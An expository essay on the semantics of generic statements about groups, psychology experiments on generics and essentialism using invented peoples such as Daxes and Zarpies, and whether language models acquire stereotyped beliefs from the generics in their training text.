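# Generic Statements About Social Groups and the Stereotyped Beliefs of Language Models

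## What is a generic statement, and why ask about it in language models?

A generic statement, or generic for short, is a sentence that generalizes about a kind or a group without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". For example, if the Daxes are an invented people, "Daxes are dishonest" is a generic, but "some Daxes are dishonest" and "this Dax is dishonest" are not. Linguists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what generics mean, and psychologists have asked whether hearing them leads people to believe that social groups have a fixed inner nature. A similar question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from text that contains many generics about people, and they might acquire overgeneralized beliefs about groups in the process.

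The three sentences commit a speaker to different claims. "This Dax is dishonest" is about one person, and proof of that person's honesty refutes it, however other Daxes behave. "Some Daxes are dishonest" requires at least one dishonest Dax, so refuting it would take a check of the whole group that found none. It is harder to say what "Daxes are dishonest" commits a speaker to. It generalizes about the group, so a listener who is about to do business with a Dax can take it as a warning. Yet the speaker can accept that a particular Dax is honest and still stand by the sentence, whereas one honest Dax would make "all Daxes are dishonest" false. How many honest Daxes it would take to refute the generic has long been disputed.

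Sentences with "all" or "some" are quantified statements, which are generalizations that specify how many or how often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test for telling them from generics, which goes back to the linguist Greg Carlson. "Most ravens are black" answers the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" does not. Adding an adverb can turn a false sentence into a true one. People reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are, but accept "books are usually paperbacks". Grammar alone doesn't identify a generic, though. "Tigers are striped" and "tigers are on the front lawn" have the same form, but only the first is about tigers in general.

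A hedge is wording that limits a claim's scope or certainty. It can be a quantifier ("some Daxes lie"), a frequency adverb ("Daxes often lie"), an attribution to a source ("according to one trader, Daxes lie") or a stated condition ("Daxes lie when the truth would land them in prison"). "All" is a quantifier but not a hedge, because it doesn't limit the claim. Writers often drop a hedge as they go on. Wodak and Leslie's *The Mark of the Plural*, a chapter on generics about race, quotes the historian Richard J. Evans's complaint that in a book on Nazi Germany, statements about "some Germans" turned into statements about "Germans" within a few pages.

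### The usual types

Generics vary widely in prevalence, the share of a group's members that have the property. Definitional generics, such as "beetles are insects", allow no exceptions. Majority generics, such as "ravens are black", hold of most members and remain true despite exceptions such as albinos. Minority characteristic generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", hold of fewer members. Only mature female ducks lay eggs, but doing so is part of ducks' nature. Striking generics, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", attribute a dangerous or appalling property to a group. Very few mosquitoes carry malaria, and the usual explanation is that the danger makes the generic acceptable despite the low prevalence.

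Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, split the majority type further, according to whether the trait comes from the nature of the kind ("tigers have stripes") or merely happens to be common ("cars have radios"). They asked 56 adults to agree or disagree with sentences of each type. Acceptance ranged from 77 percent for striking generics to 96 percent for generics like "tigers have stripes". Sentences such as "Canadians are right-handed" got only 38 percent, even though right-handedness is far more common among Canadians than egg-laying is among ducks, so prevalence alone cannot explain which generics people accept. The same adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" and similar falsehoods about half the time. Leslie and colleagues named this effect generic overgeneralization, meaning that people accept a false "all" statement because they accept the matching generic.

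The mosquito sentence may be acceptable because of cue validity rather than danger. Cue validity is how strongly having a property indicates membership of the group rather than of comparable groups. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between prevalence and cue validity with two questions from earlier work on human judgments. Prevalence is how likely a duck is to lay eggs, and cue validity is how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. Malaria has high cue validity for mosquitoes because an insect that carries it is almost certainly a mosquito. Whether fear or cue validity is the explanation matters for social groups. If fear lowers the prevalence needed for a generic to sound true, a handful of crimes could be enough to make people accept "Daxes are violent". *The original sin of cognition*, a paper by Sarah-Jane Leslie, ties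 a class of prejudiced beliefs to this effect of fear, but later experiments have cast doubt on whether it operates for human groups.

### Stereotypes and two ways to explain them

A stereotype is a generalized belief that attributes a trait to a social group, whereas a generic is a sentence, and each can occur without the other. A shopkeeper who believes Daxes are dishonest may watch every Dax who comes in but never say anything about them. An anthropologist who doesn't believe it may write "Daxes are dishonest" to report what the neighbours think.

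Two people who share a stereotype can explain it differently. One explanation is essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden, inborn and lasting nature that causes their traits. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review of research on generics and stereotyping, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues list beliefs that often accompany essentialism, including that the category has sharp boundaries and that people discovered it rather than invented it. Someone who believes Daxes are dishonest by nature would expect a Dax baby raised by honest non-Daxes to become dishonest anyway. Psychologists use adoption stories like this to test for essentialism.

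A structural explanation attributes a group's trait to the group's social circumstances. Neufeld and colleagues use the example "girls play with dolls." An essentialist would explain this by a caring disposition in girls, while a structural explanation would cite toy stores that stock dolls in the girls' section. Similarly, Daxes might lie because the courts won't hear their testimony, rather than because lying is in their nature. Both explanations support the generic "Daxes lie" and predict that the next Dax will lie too, but only the structural one gives a reason to expect less lying if the courts changed.

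Texts about real groups often leave out the circumstances that might explain how their members behave. Wodak and Leslie cite a Spanish textbook from 1961 that describes the typical Spaniard as a man of feeling with a weak sense of solidarity. A later critic pointed out that Spain was then a repressive dictatorship, which might partly explain these traits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the philosopher Sally Haslanger's objection to such sentences applies even if they are true. If most women did defer to men, "women are submissive" would still invite the conclusion that submission lies in women's nature. Researchers disagree about whether the generic form itself pushes people toward that conclusion or whether "most women" would do the same.

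### What a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The system writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation.

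The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers give the model the beginning of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. They do this over a large part of the public internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable answers, which makes a text predictor behave like an assistant. Developers commonly also have people rate the model's answers, then train it to favour the kind that people rated higher.

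Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

If a model gives "dishonest" a probability of 1/4 after "Daxes are", the word's surprisal is 2 bits, and if the probability is 1/1,024, it is 10 bits. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the training text.

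Truth is not part of that objective. A model trained on a thousand pamphlets against the Daxes would assign a high probability to "dishonest" as a description of them simply because pamphleteers write it. Some sceptics conclude that a system built to predict sequences cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people write. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models have beliefs.

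### Model beliefs

"Model belief" will mean a stable pattern in how a model answers, infers and assigns probabilities. The term carries no claim about consciousness.

The word "stable" matters most here because a single answer is weak evidence. A model's reply can change with chance in sampling or a slight rewording of the question. With social groups, instruction tuning may also have taught a model to answer "Are Daxes dishonest?" with a polite remark about not judging individuals by their group, yet the same model may make the thief a Dax when asked to finish a story about a stolen purse. Before attributing a belief to the model, one would want consistent evidence from its estimate of how many Daxes cheat, its prediction about a Dax who finds a wallet, and the surprisal of "honest" and "dishonest" in neutral contexts. One would also want these results to differ from those for other groups.

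In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they showed it a text that asserted the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the error. Either test alone would have supported a confident conclusion about whether the model believed the law, but the two conclusions contradict each other.

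Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a model's internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate where the model can be expected to have learned the answer, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across topics, and influence the output. Accuracy is a condition on the system of beliefs as a whole, so a false stereotype can still count as a belief.

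However, one question can sometimes provide most of the information that many would. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of several hundred cases: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses. It did so with good accuracy for highly capable models, and for the best of them, asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. But Smolin and Wilder needed the other 15 responses to show that the one answer could be trusted, and none of the three domains concerned the traits of social groups, where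 developers have the most reason to train a model's explicit answers away from its other behaviour.

### A chain of four claims

The hypothesis under examination is easy to state in one breath: models read generics about people and become prejudiced. It is really four claims:

1. Training text contains many generics about people.
2. Models read these generics as broad claims about the groups.
3. Training stores the claims as model beliefs.
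4. The beliefs show in what models write and decide.

Each can fail while the others hold.

The abundance of generics is the easiest to check. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGen*, searched some 50 million documents from a pretraining collection and extracted about 3.18 million generics, compared with fewer than a million similar quantified statements. The most common word in the generics was "people", which was not among the 50 most common words in a sample of the surrounding documents. "Women" and "children" were also frequent in the generics. The search found about one generic for every 16 documents, but the true number is certainly higher because it only counted plural subjects near the start of a present-tense sentence. The count doesn't show how many of these sentences are stereotypes, since the collection includes both "Starving people grab the bread first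 and run with it" and "car seats save lives".

A model that reads "Daxes are dishonest" might interpret it as applying to nearly every Dax or only to a good many. Abassy and colleagues found that when twelve models judge whether a generic is acceptable, they weigh prevalence against cue validity roughly as people do, but whether the property is striking makes almost no difference to their judgments. This is evidence about which generics models accept, but it doesn't settle how much they infer from one. For example, a model could accept "ducks lay eggs" while estimating that half of ducks lay eggs.

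Slocum and colleagues showed that a language model can store beliefs from its training text. When they trained a model on 40,000 invented documents per claim, it often acquired false beliefs that carried over to related tasks and held up under challenge. However, those documents all agreed with one another and concerned matters such as the right oven temperature for a cake, whereas ordinary text about a social group mixes generics, statistics, life stories and rebuttals. A model might also learn to predict the sentence "Daxes are dishonest" without concluding anything about a particular Dax.

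A model's outputs can be misleading about its beliefs. Instruction tuning may keep a model from expressing a belief it holds. A model may also express a belief it doesn't hold. If asked to shorten a report that 40 of 60 Daxes in one town had lied to a tax collector, it may write "Daxes lie to tax collectors" just because short summaries omit numbers. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model responses, looks for a group term, a generalizing grammatical form and an enduring trait ascribed to the group as a whole. These are features of wording, so a search for them will flag such a statement whether it comes from a belief or from summarizing.

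Even if a model plainly holds a stereotype and acts on it, that would not show that generics caused the stereotype. Ten thousand stories about individual Dax swindlers could produce the same belief without a single generic. Attributing the belief to generics requires a comparison in which the content stays the same and only the wording changes. The result matters in practice because rewriting "Daxes" as "some Daxes" in the training text should help if the wording is the cause, but will do very little if the cause is which traits the text pairs with which groups, and how often.

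## What does a generic say about how many members have the trait?

Changing "Daxes are dishonest" to "some Daxes are dishonest" probably changes the claim about the Daxes as well as the wording. How much the claim changes depends on what the generic means.

A generic can't mean that at least some fixed share of a group has the trait. People accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", yet only adult male lions have manes, so more lions are male than have manes. Any share low enough to make "lions have manes" true would also make "lions are male" true.

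### What the silent word might mean

Most linguists assume that a generic contains a word nobody pronounces. In "lions usually have manes", the adverb "usually" links a condition (being a lion) to a result (having a mane). The standard analysis gives the generic the same structure, with a silent operator called Gen where the adverb would be:

Gen x [x is a lion] [x has a mane]

An ambiguous sentence can be given different readings by filling the two brackets differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Carlson's example "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific", which can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that the region regularly produces some. The philosopher David Liebesman doesn't use Gen and treats "lions have manes" like "dodos are extinct", as a statement about the kind itself. But "cats lick themselves" would then seem to mean that the kind licks the kind,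 when it is about each cat washing its own fur.

Gen by itself is only a placeholder in the structure and doesn't specify how many lions must have manes. According to *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024), there is no consensus on what Gen means or even whether it exists.

The linguist Ariel Cohen uses probabilities to define when a generic is true, and he allows two readings. "Tigers are striped" is true on the absolute reading, because a randomly chosen tiger is more likely than not to be striped. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true on the relative reading, because a mosquito is more likely than another insect to carry it. "Lions have manes" is also true on the relative reading, because a lion is more likely than other animals to have a mane. But "lions are male" is false on both readings, because about half of lions are male, as in most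 other species.

Most bees are sterile, yet "bees are sterile" sounds false. Cohen therefore requires the probability to be high enough within every salient subdivision of the kind, and queen bees are not sterile. But sex is also an obvious way to subdivide lions, and lionesses don't have manes, so this condition makes it hard to explain why "lions have manes" sounds true. It also fits badly with an experiment in which adults readily accepted generics about traits found in only one such subdivision. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel raises a problem for Cohen's relative reading. He imagines that most Dutch sailors are very bad but some are among the best in the world, and that the Dutch have a larger share of these excellent sailors than the Germans or the French. The relative reading makes "Dutchmen are good sailors" true because the Dutch outdo comparable groups, but the sentence sounds false.

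Nickel is one of several theorists who hold that a generic describes what is normal for a kind. He also objects to reading generics as "more than half", because "elephants live in Africa and Asia" is true, although more than half of elephants can't live in each place. In one well-known version of the normality account, "dogs have four legs" is true because every dog, including one that lost a leg in an accident, would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it. This reading makes generics about people strong claims, because if "Daxes are dishonest" describes the normal Dax, then honest Daxes are the ones who need explaining.

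Normality accounts can explain exceptions caused by accidents, but a lioness is a perfectly normal lion without a mane. Defenders reply that "lions have manes" is tacitly about male lions. It is then hard to see why "lions are male" can't also be tacitly about male lions, which would make it trivially true. There is also evidence against the tacit restriction. People are more willing to agree that an arbitrary duck lays eggs than that it is female, which is hard to explain if they accept "ducks lay eggs" only by thinking of females. Normality accounts also have trouble explaining why "mosquitoes carry the virus" seems true, since a normal mosquito carries no virus.

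Rachel Sterken, another philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to look for one meaning. She argues that Gen works like "here" or "now", which pick out different things on different occasions. When parents say "cats are black" to teach a child what cats are, the sentence seems to be true only if all cats are black. When a pupil says it in answer to "What colours do cats come in?", it is enough that some cats are black. In her view, the speaker's intention determines both how many members the sentence covers and which ones, as long as a suitably informed hearer could recognize that intention. So a speaker can use "lions have manes" to talk about only male lions.

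The usual objection is that this account makes generics too flexible, since "Tigers don't have stripes" is false whatever the speaker has in mind. Sterken also holds that people who accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" are mistaken, so cases that don't fit the account can be explained away. Still, the account describes something familiar from arguments about groups. Someone who has said "Daxes are dishonest" and then meets three honest ones can reply that the remark was only about the traders.

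Sarah-Jane Leslie denies that generics are about quantities. On her account, they express the mind's default way of generalizing, which infants use before they can handle words such as "most". Whether a generic is true depends on the sort of property it mentions. If the property is striking, or characteristic of the kind (as ways of moving or reproducing are for animals), a few members who have it are enough, provided that the others merely lack it and don't have a rival property instead. For any other property, almost all members must have it. People accept "Lions have manes" because lionesses merely lack manes, but they reject "Lions are male" because lionesses have the rival property of being female.

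Evidence from language and child development favours Leslie's account. Children understand by about 30 months that generics allow exceptions, and throughout the preschool years they tend to treat sentences with "all", "most" and "some" as if they were generics. Few languages, if any, have a word for Gen, which makes sense if generalizing is the mind's default and needs no word to trigger it. But the account lacks a test, independent of people's verdicts, for which properties are characteristic and whether an exception merely lacks the property or has a rival one. This problem is worse for traits of people. An honest Dax might merely lack dishonesty, in which case "Daxes are dishonest" can still be true, or might have the rival property of honesty, in which case the sentence may be false.

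Language models provide recent evidence on whether Gen is a quantifier. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that models assign to compare thousands of naturally occurring generics with quantified sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about what quantifiers mean, as well as differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. The paper concludes that generics are not quantificational. Abassy and colleagues summarize the argument as showing that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

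That is good evidence against treating Gen as a silent "most" or "usually". It is weaker evidence against Sterken, who never claimed that one quantity fits every generic. The argument also assumes that differences in probability reflect differences in meaning, but they can have other causes. For example, a writer would be more likely to mention the other ravens after "most ravens are black" than after "ravens are black", even if the two sentences were true in exactly the same circumstances.

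### What a listener can work out

Even if a generic encodes no quantity, a listener who hears "Daxes cheat at cards" forms some idea of how many do. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) gives a mathematical model of how this happens. It starts from the simplest meaning available, a threshold on the prevalence of the trait, h. "Some Daxes cheat" is true if h is above 0, and "most Daxes cheat" is true if h is above 0.5. The generic is true if h is above a threshold θ, which the listener doesn't know.

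The listener starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of h, based on how common the trait is in other groups. On hearing the generic, the listener keeps only the combinations of h and θ that make it true:

belief(h, θ) ∝ prior(h) × prior(θ) × [1 if h > θ, otherwise 0]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Tessler and Goodman treat every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so prior(θ) is constant and drops out. The listener wants to know about h, not θ, and so adds up the result over all thresholds. For a given h, the thresholds that make the generic true are those from 0 up to h, which are a fraction h of all of them. If h is 0.3, for instance, 30 percent of the possible thresholds lie below it. What remains is

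belief(h) ∝ prior(h) × h

A generic thus rules out a prevalence of zero and favours each other value in proportion to its size.

Suppose a traveller knows ten peoples. In six, nobody cheats at cards, in three, 30 percent do, and in one, 90 percent do. The traveller has never met a Dax, and so gives these three prevalences probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the Daxes. On hearing "Daxes cheat", the traveller multiplies each probability by its prevalence, which gives weights of 0.6 × 0 = 0, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The last two weights are equal, so 30 percent and 90 percent each get a probability of one half, and the traveller's average estimate is that 60 percent of Daxes cheat.

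| Share of Daxes who cheat | Before any statement | After "some Daxes cheat" | After "Daxes cheat" | After "most Daxes cheat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average estimate | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

In this example the generic falls between "some" and "most", but the figures depend on the prior. If exactly half the members of every people cheated, the traveller would learn nothing from the generic. The model explains the lion examples in the same way. Every species is about half male, so a listener learns nothing from "lions are male", but most species have no manes, so "lions have manes" is informative. Tessler and Goodman use robins as their example, and their model treats "robins are female" as uninformative, not false. In an earlier experiment, people did give that sentence a middling rating.

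To model when people accept a generic, Tessler and Goodman imagine a speaker who knows the true prevalence and must either utter the generic or stay silent. The speaker chooses the option that leads the listener to assign a higher probability to the true prevalence. By the formula above, hearing the generic multiplies the listener's probability for each h by h divided by the prior average, so the speaker prefers the generic exactly when the trait is more common in the group than the listener would have expected. This explains how "mosquitoes carry malaria" can be acceptable at a very low prevalence, because the average for other animals is even lower. The explanation doesn't require a fear of malaria, although people may also expect dangerous traits to be rare, which would lower the prior average and make generics about such traits easier to accept.

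By the same arithmetic, an honest speaker can mislead. If 30 percent of Daxes cheat, the rate is higher than the 18 percent the traveller expects, so the speaker should choose the generic over silence. The traveller then estimates 60 percent, twice the true figure. But this exaggeration depends on the speaker having only those two options. If the speaker could also say "some Daxes cheat", that would be the better choice for conveying 30 percent, because the traveller would then give the true figure a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.50.

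The h in the model is an expectation about the next member of the group, which can differ from a count of past cases. Tessler and Goodman use an example of Cohen's in which all nine US Supreme Court justices happen to have even social security numbers. "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" still sounds wrong, because nobody thinks the next justice is more likely than chance to have one. Using expectations makes the model more plausible but harder to refute, since any mismatch with the actual prevalence can be attributed to what people expect. Tessler and Goodman reduce this problem by measuring people's background beliefs in separate experiments, and the model's predictions then closely match people's acceptance of generics.

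### Traits that set a group apart

Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, took a more direct route and fitted a formula to people's ratings. For generics that attribute a feature to a kind, it is

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is acceptability, from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). P is the prevalence people expect, from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity, from −3 to +3. A separate group of participants rated P and C. The last term means that each factor adds less to acceptability when the other is higher. At a prevalence of 20, an extra point of cue validity adds 0.96 to acceptability, but at a prevalence of 90 it adds only 0.26.

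Two rare properties illustrate the effect of cue validity. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" and "tigers are albino" had similar prevalence (23.61 and 21.57) but different cue validity (2.26 and −1.30).

Mosquitoes: −1.81 + 0.94 + 2.62 − 0.53 ≈ 1.2

Tigers: −1.81 + 0.86 − 1.51 + 0.28 ≈ −2.2

The formula predicts that people will accept one and reject the other, although their prevalence is almost the same. People rated them 2.26 and −1.17, so the formula's scores are about a point too low for both, but the difference between them is right. For the lions, the formula gives 1.8 for manes and 1.1 for maleness, while people's ratings were 1.53 and 0.23, so the order is right but the gap is too small. Prevalence and cue validity together explain 55 percent of the variance in people's ratings, according to Abassy and colleagues, who used the formula to represent human judgments in their tests of language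 models.

The formula is least accurate for the generics most relevant to stereotypes. For "Canadians are right-handed", "teachers are female" and "engineers are male" it predicts an acceptability of about 1, but people rated them −0.87, −0.50 and −1.29. Ryu and colleagues suggest that people know enough about other people to think of counterexamples easily, or that they avoid endorsing anything that sounds like a stereotype. The second explanation would mean that ratings understate what people believe. Neither explanation can be complete, because the same raters readily accepted "US presidents are over 35" and "preschoolers cannot vote". But those two sentences describe legal requirements, and the set contained too few sentences about people to distinguish between the explanations.

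Cue validity also depends on what one compares the group with. When Ryu and colleagues asked how likely a toy that wears a dress is to be a doll, the average answer was 2.00. An earlier study that didn't restrict the question to toys got 0.47, presumably because princesses wear dresses too. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020) argue in *Generics and Alternatives* that interpreting a generic involves alternatives to the group, to the feature and to the background causes.

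*Why boys cry and don't cry* (Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller, 2026) builds a general account around such comparisons. A listener may take "boys don't cry" as a rule for boys, which they endorse or reject rather than judge true or false. If they take it as a description, by default they compare the trait's prevalence in the group with its prevalence in an alternative group. If no alternative comes to mind, they consider only its prevalence in the group. How large the figure must be depends on the content of the sentence and the context.

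Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of comparison, prevalence and danger. Participants saw how many of 180 members of each of two invented alien groups had a feature, then judged a generic about one of the groups. About 75, 50 or 25 percent of that group had the feature, and the other group's figure was about 20 points lower, equal or 20 points higher. Half the features were dangerous. The theories make different predictions for a group at 75 percent compared with one at 55, and a group at 25 percent compared with one at 5. If only prevalence matters, the generic should seem more justified in the first case. If people subtract one figure from the other, it should seem equally justified in both. If they divide, it should seem much more justified in the second case, where the feature is five times as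 common as in the comparison group. If people accept generics about dangerous features at lower prevalence, danger should make the most difference at 25 percent, where prevalence alone gives the weakest support.

Abassy and colleagues report that comparison between the groups mattered, while danger seemed to have an effect only at intermediate prevalence. This weakens the idea that fear makes people accept generics about rare dangers. However, the participants were given exact counts and a comparison group, which people outside a laboratory have to supply themselves. "Daxes are dishonest" may be fair if Daxes are compared with scrupulous neighbours but unfair if they are compared with neighbours who are smugglers. The sentence doesn't name the comparison, so a reader can easily make a different one from the writer's.

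### Why one honest Dax changes nothing

Some theorists have proposed that generics express stereotypes, so that "snakes are slimy" describes the stereotypical snake. But a widespread false belief would then make the sentence true, and snakes are not slimy however many people think so. Bosse (2022), in *Stereotyping and generics*, reverses the relation by arguing that a stereotype about Daxes contains a belief in the proposition that "Daxes are dishonest" expresses, along with images, feelings and habits of attention that aren't beliefs. For her, a pattern of dispositions to act as if something were true counts as a belief.

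This would explain why stereotypes persist despite counterexamples. The belief allows exceptions, so an honest Dax does not refute it, just as penguins do not refute "birds fly".

Bosse adds that several kinds of fact can make the same generic true. "Dogs bark" might be true because most dogs bark, because barking is characteristic of dogs, or because dogs are able and disposed to bark. Other generics are true because of what members of a group should do. Some philosophers think the context selects the relevant kind of fact. Others, including Bosse, think the same generic can be true in any of these ways. For dogs the difference hardly matters, because the facts occur together and explain one another. Most dogs bark because they are disposed to. Bosse argues that people learn to expect this, so someone who accepts a generic because of one such fact tends to assume the others as well. For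 example, someone who hears that many Daxes lied to a tax collector tends to conclude that Daxes are liars by nature and that the next one will lie too.

It also means that a critic has several claims to refute. Suppose a survey shows that only one Dax in ten lies. That would refute "most Daxes lie", but someone who believes "Daxes lie" can answer that lying is still typical of Daxes because other peoples lie less. If other peoples lie just as much, the believer can say that Daxes have an inborn disposition to lie but lack the opportunity. Given evidence against that disposition, the believer can point to the many Daxes who do lie. Each reply appeals to a different fact, but the sentence stays the same, so the believer may not notice the shift.

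It is unclear how much of people's actual stubbornness comes from this, since people also cling to beliefs about "all" or "most" members of a group, and dislike of the group could explain a good deal of it. The account does imply that some counterexamples will work better than others. Bosse gives the example of a child who hears that kangaroos have pouches and concludes that nearly all of them do. The child would stop making this inference after learning that pouches are for carrying young that drink milk, and that males produce no milk, because these facts explain why only some kangaroos have pouches. Meeting a tenth honest Dax provides no such explanation, but learning that the courts refuse to hear Dax testimony might.

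## Does generic wording make people essentialize groups?

A person who learns that the courts refuse to hear Dax testimony has a reason to blame the courts for Dax lying. Many psychologists and philosophers think that generics instead lead people to explain behavior by the group's nature. They think someone who keeps hearing "Daxes do this" and "Daxes do that" comes to believe that Daxes share an inborn nature, even if nobody mentions one and the traits are harmless. The best-known evidence comes from experiments about an invented people called Zarpies.

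### The Zarpie picture book

In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek gave adults and three- and four-year-olds a picture book about Zarpies. Each of its 16 pages showed one Zarpie with some trait. One group read generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), a second read about labelled individuals ("this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"), and a third read about individuals without the label ("this one sleeps in tall trees"). The researchers then asked questions that test for essentialism. In one, participants had to decide whether a Zarpie child adopted by a non-Zarpie would resemble its birth mother or its adoptive mother. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both adults and children gave more essentialist answers after reading generics than after reading either kind of statement about individuals.

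In another study in the series, researchers led parents to take an essentialist view of Zarpies, and the parents more than doubled their use of generics about Zarpies when talking to their children. The two results suggest that parents could pass essentialism on to their children by using generics about the groups they essentialize.

*How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reports that later experiments found the same effect in children up to age nine. The effect lasted at least several days, and signs of it appeared before age three.

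The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017), objects that these experiments compare a sentence that attributes a trait to many Zarpies, "Zarpies sleep in trees", with one that attributes it to a single Zarpie, "this Zarpie sleeps in trees". Someone who hears of trait after trait that Zarpies share has some reason to suspect a common nature, and would have the same reason after hearing "most Zarpies" or "many Zarpies". Unless researchers test those wordings too, they can't tell whether the generic form matters or only the number of Zarpies it seems to cover. "This Zarpie" may also be a misleading baseline, since a children's book that introduced cats with "this cat has a tail" would suggest that other cats have none.

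Zhang, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*, tested something close to this second worry. They start from a mathematical model of a listener who wants to know how much the members of a group have in common. Let θ be the probability that any given trait belongs to the group as a whole and not just to the individual who shows it. Each generic about a new trait is then like a coin that lands heads. If the listener begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely and takes the sentences literally, n generics in a row give

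expected θ = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 0.5 before any statement and about 0.94 after 16 generics. Taken literally, "this Zarpie eats flowers" contains no information about θ. But a listener may wonder why the speaker didn't simply say "Zarpies eat flowers", conclude that the trait isn't typical, and lower θ.

Zhang and colleagues divided 284 American adults into three groups. One watched a video in which a narrator went through a picture book about Zarpies using generics, one watched a version with "this Zarpie" statements, and one saw neither. All of them then imagined Zarpies with traits that neither video had mentioned, such as painting their hands yellow, and estimated what percentage of Zarpies had each trait. Compared with seeing no video, hearing generics raised the estimates by 0.37 on the scale of the statistical analysis, and hearing "this Zarpie" statements lowered them by 0.46.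 The statements about individuals therefore accounted for more than half of the difference between the two video groups. Saul was right to distrust such statements as a baseline, although the generics also had an effect of their own. They made people more willing to generalize about Zarpies, but the researchers didn't ask whether Zarpie traits are inborn, and no group heard statements about "most Zarpies".

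### "Most Zarpies" against "Zarpies"

Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) ran the missing comparison between generics and other wordings in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing*. They told 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults about the traits of Zarpies, using generics, "most", "many", "some" or "this". They measured generalizing separately from essentializing. Generalizing meant expecting a new Zarpie to have the trait too. Essentializing meant, for example, expecting a Zarpie child to have the trait even after growing up somewhere else.

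Generics, "most" and "many" all led adults to generalize, and children to a lesser extent. Among adults, "most" and "many" had a larger effect than the generic. None of the three increased essentializing in either age group. Saying "this Zarpie" instead of "some Zarpies" did not reduce generalizing or essentializing, so this result does not support the idea that talking about individuals is safer.

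A second study, with 100 more children and 112 adults, replaced the quantifiers with pictures that showed a high or low proportion of Zarpies with the trait. Again, neither the generics nor the pictures increased essentializing. Adults generalized more after generics than after either kind of picture, so generics apparently convey something that seeing many Zarpies with the trait does not. The study did not test whether "most" would also produce more generalization than the pictures.

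These null results are hard to reconcile with the 2012 findings, and samples of this size could miss a modest effect. They also conflict with a more recent experiment by Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025), *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*. Participants read generic, quantified or specific statements about invented groups, then rated the groups on ten dimensions of essentialism. Generics produced more essentialist ratings than the other two. This is the most direct evidence that the generic form has an effect that quantifiers don't, but its strength depends heavily on which quantifiers the researchers used, and their one-page conference abstract doesn't specify them. A difference between generics and "some Zarpies" would be much weaker evidence than a difference between generics and "most Zarpies", because "some" suggests a smaller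 share of the group.

Differences in what the studies measured may also explain part of the conflict. Shapira and colleagues conclude that people came to see the groups as natural kinds about which one can safely generalize. Hoicka and colleagues would count the belief that one can safely generalize about a group as generalizing, and they also found that generics increase generalizing.

### A kind or an essence

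Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil, two psychologists at Yale, have built an alternative account on this distinction. In their account, a kind is a category whose members reliably share many traits, so that something learned about one member probably holds for the others. People can think of a group as a kind without thinking that anything inside its members makes them alike. They might think the members are alike because of their upbringing. Essentialism adds the belief that the cause is internal and natural.

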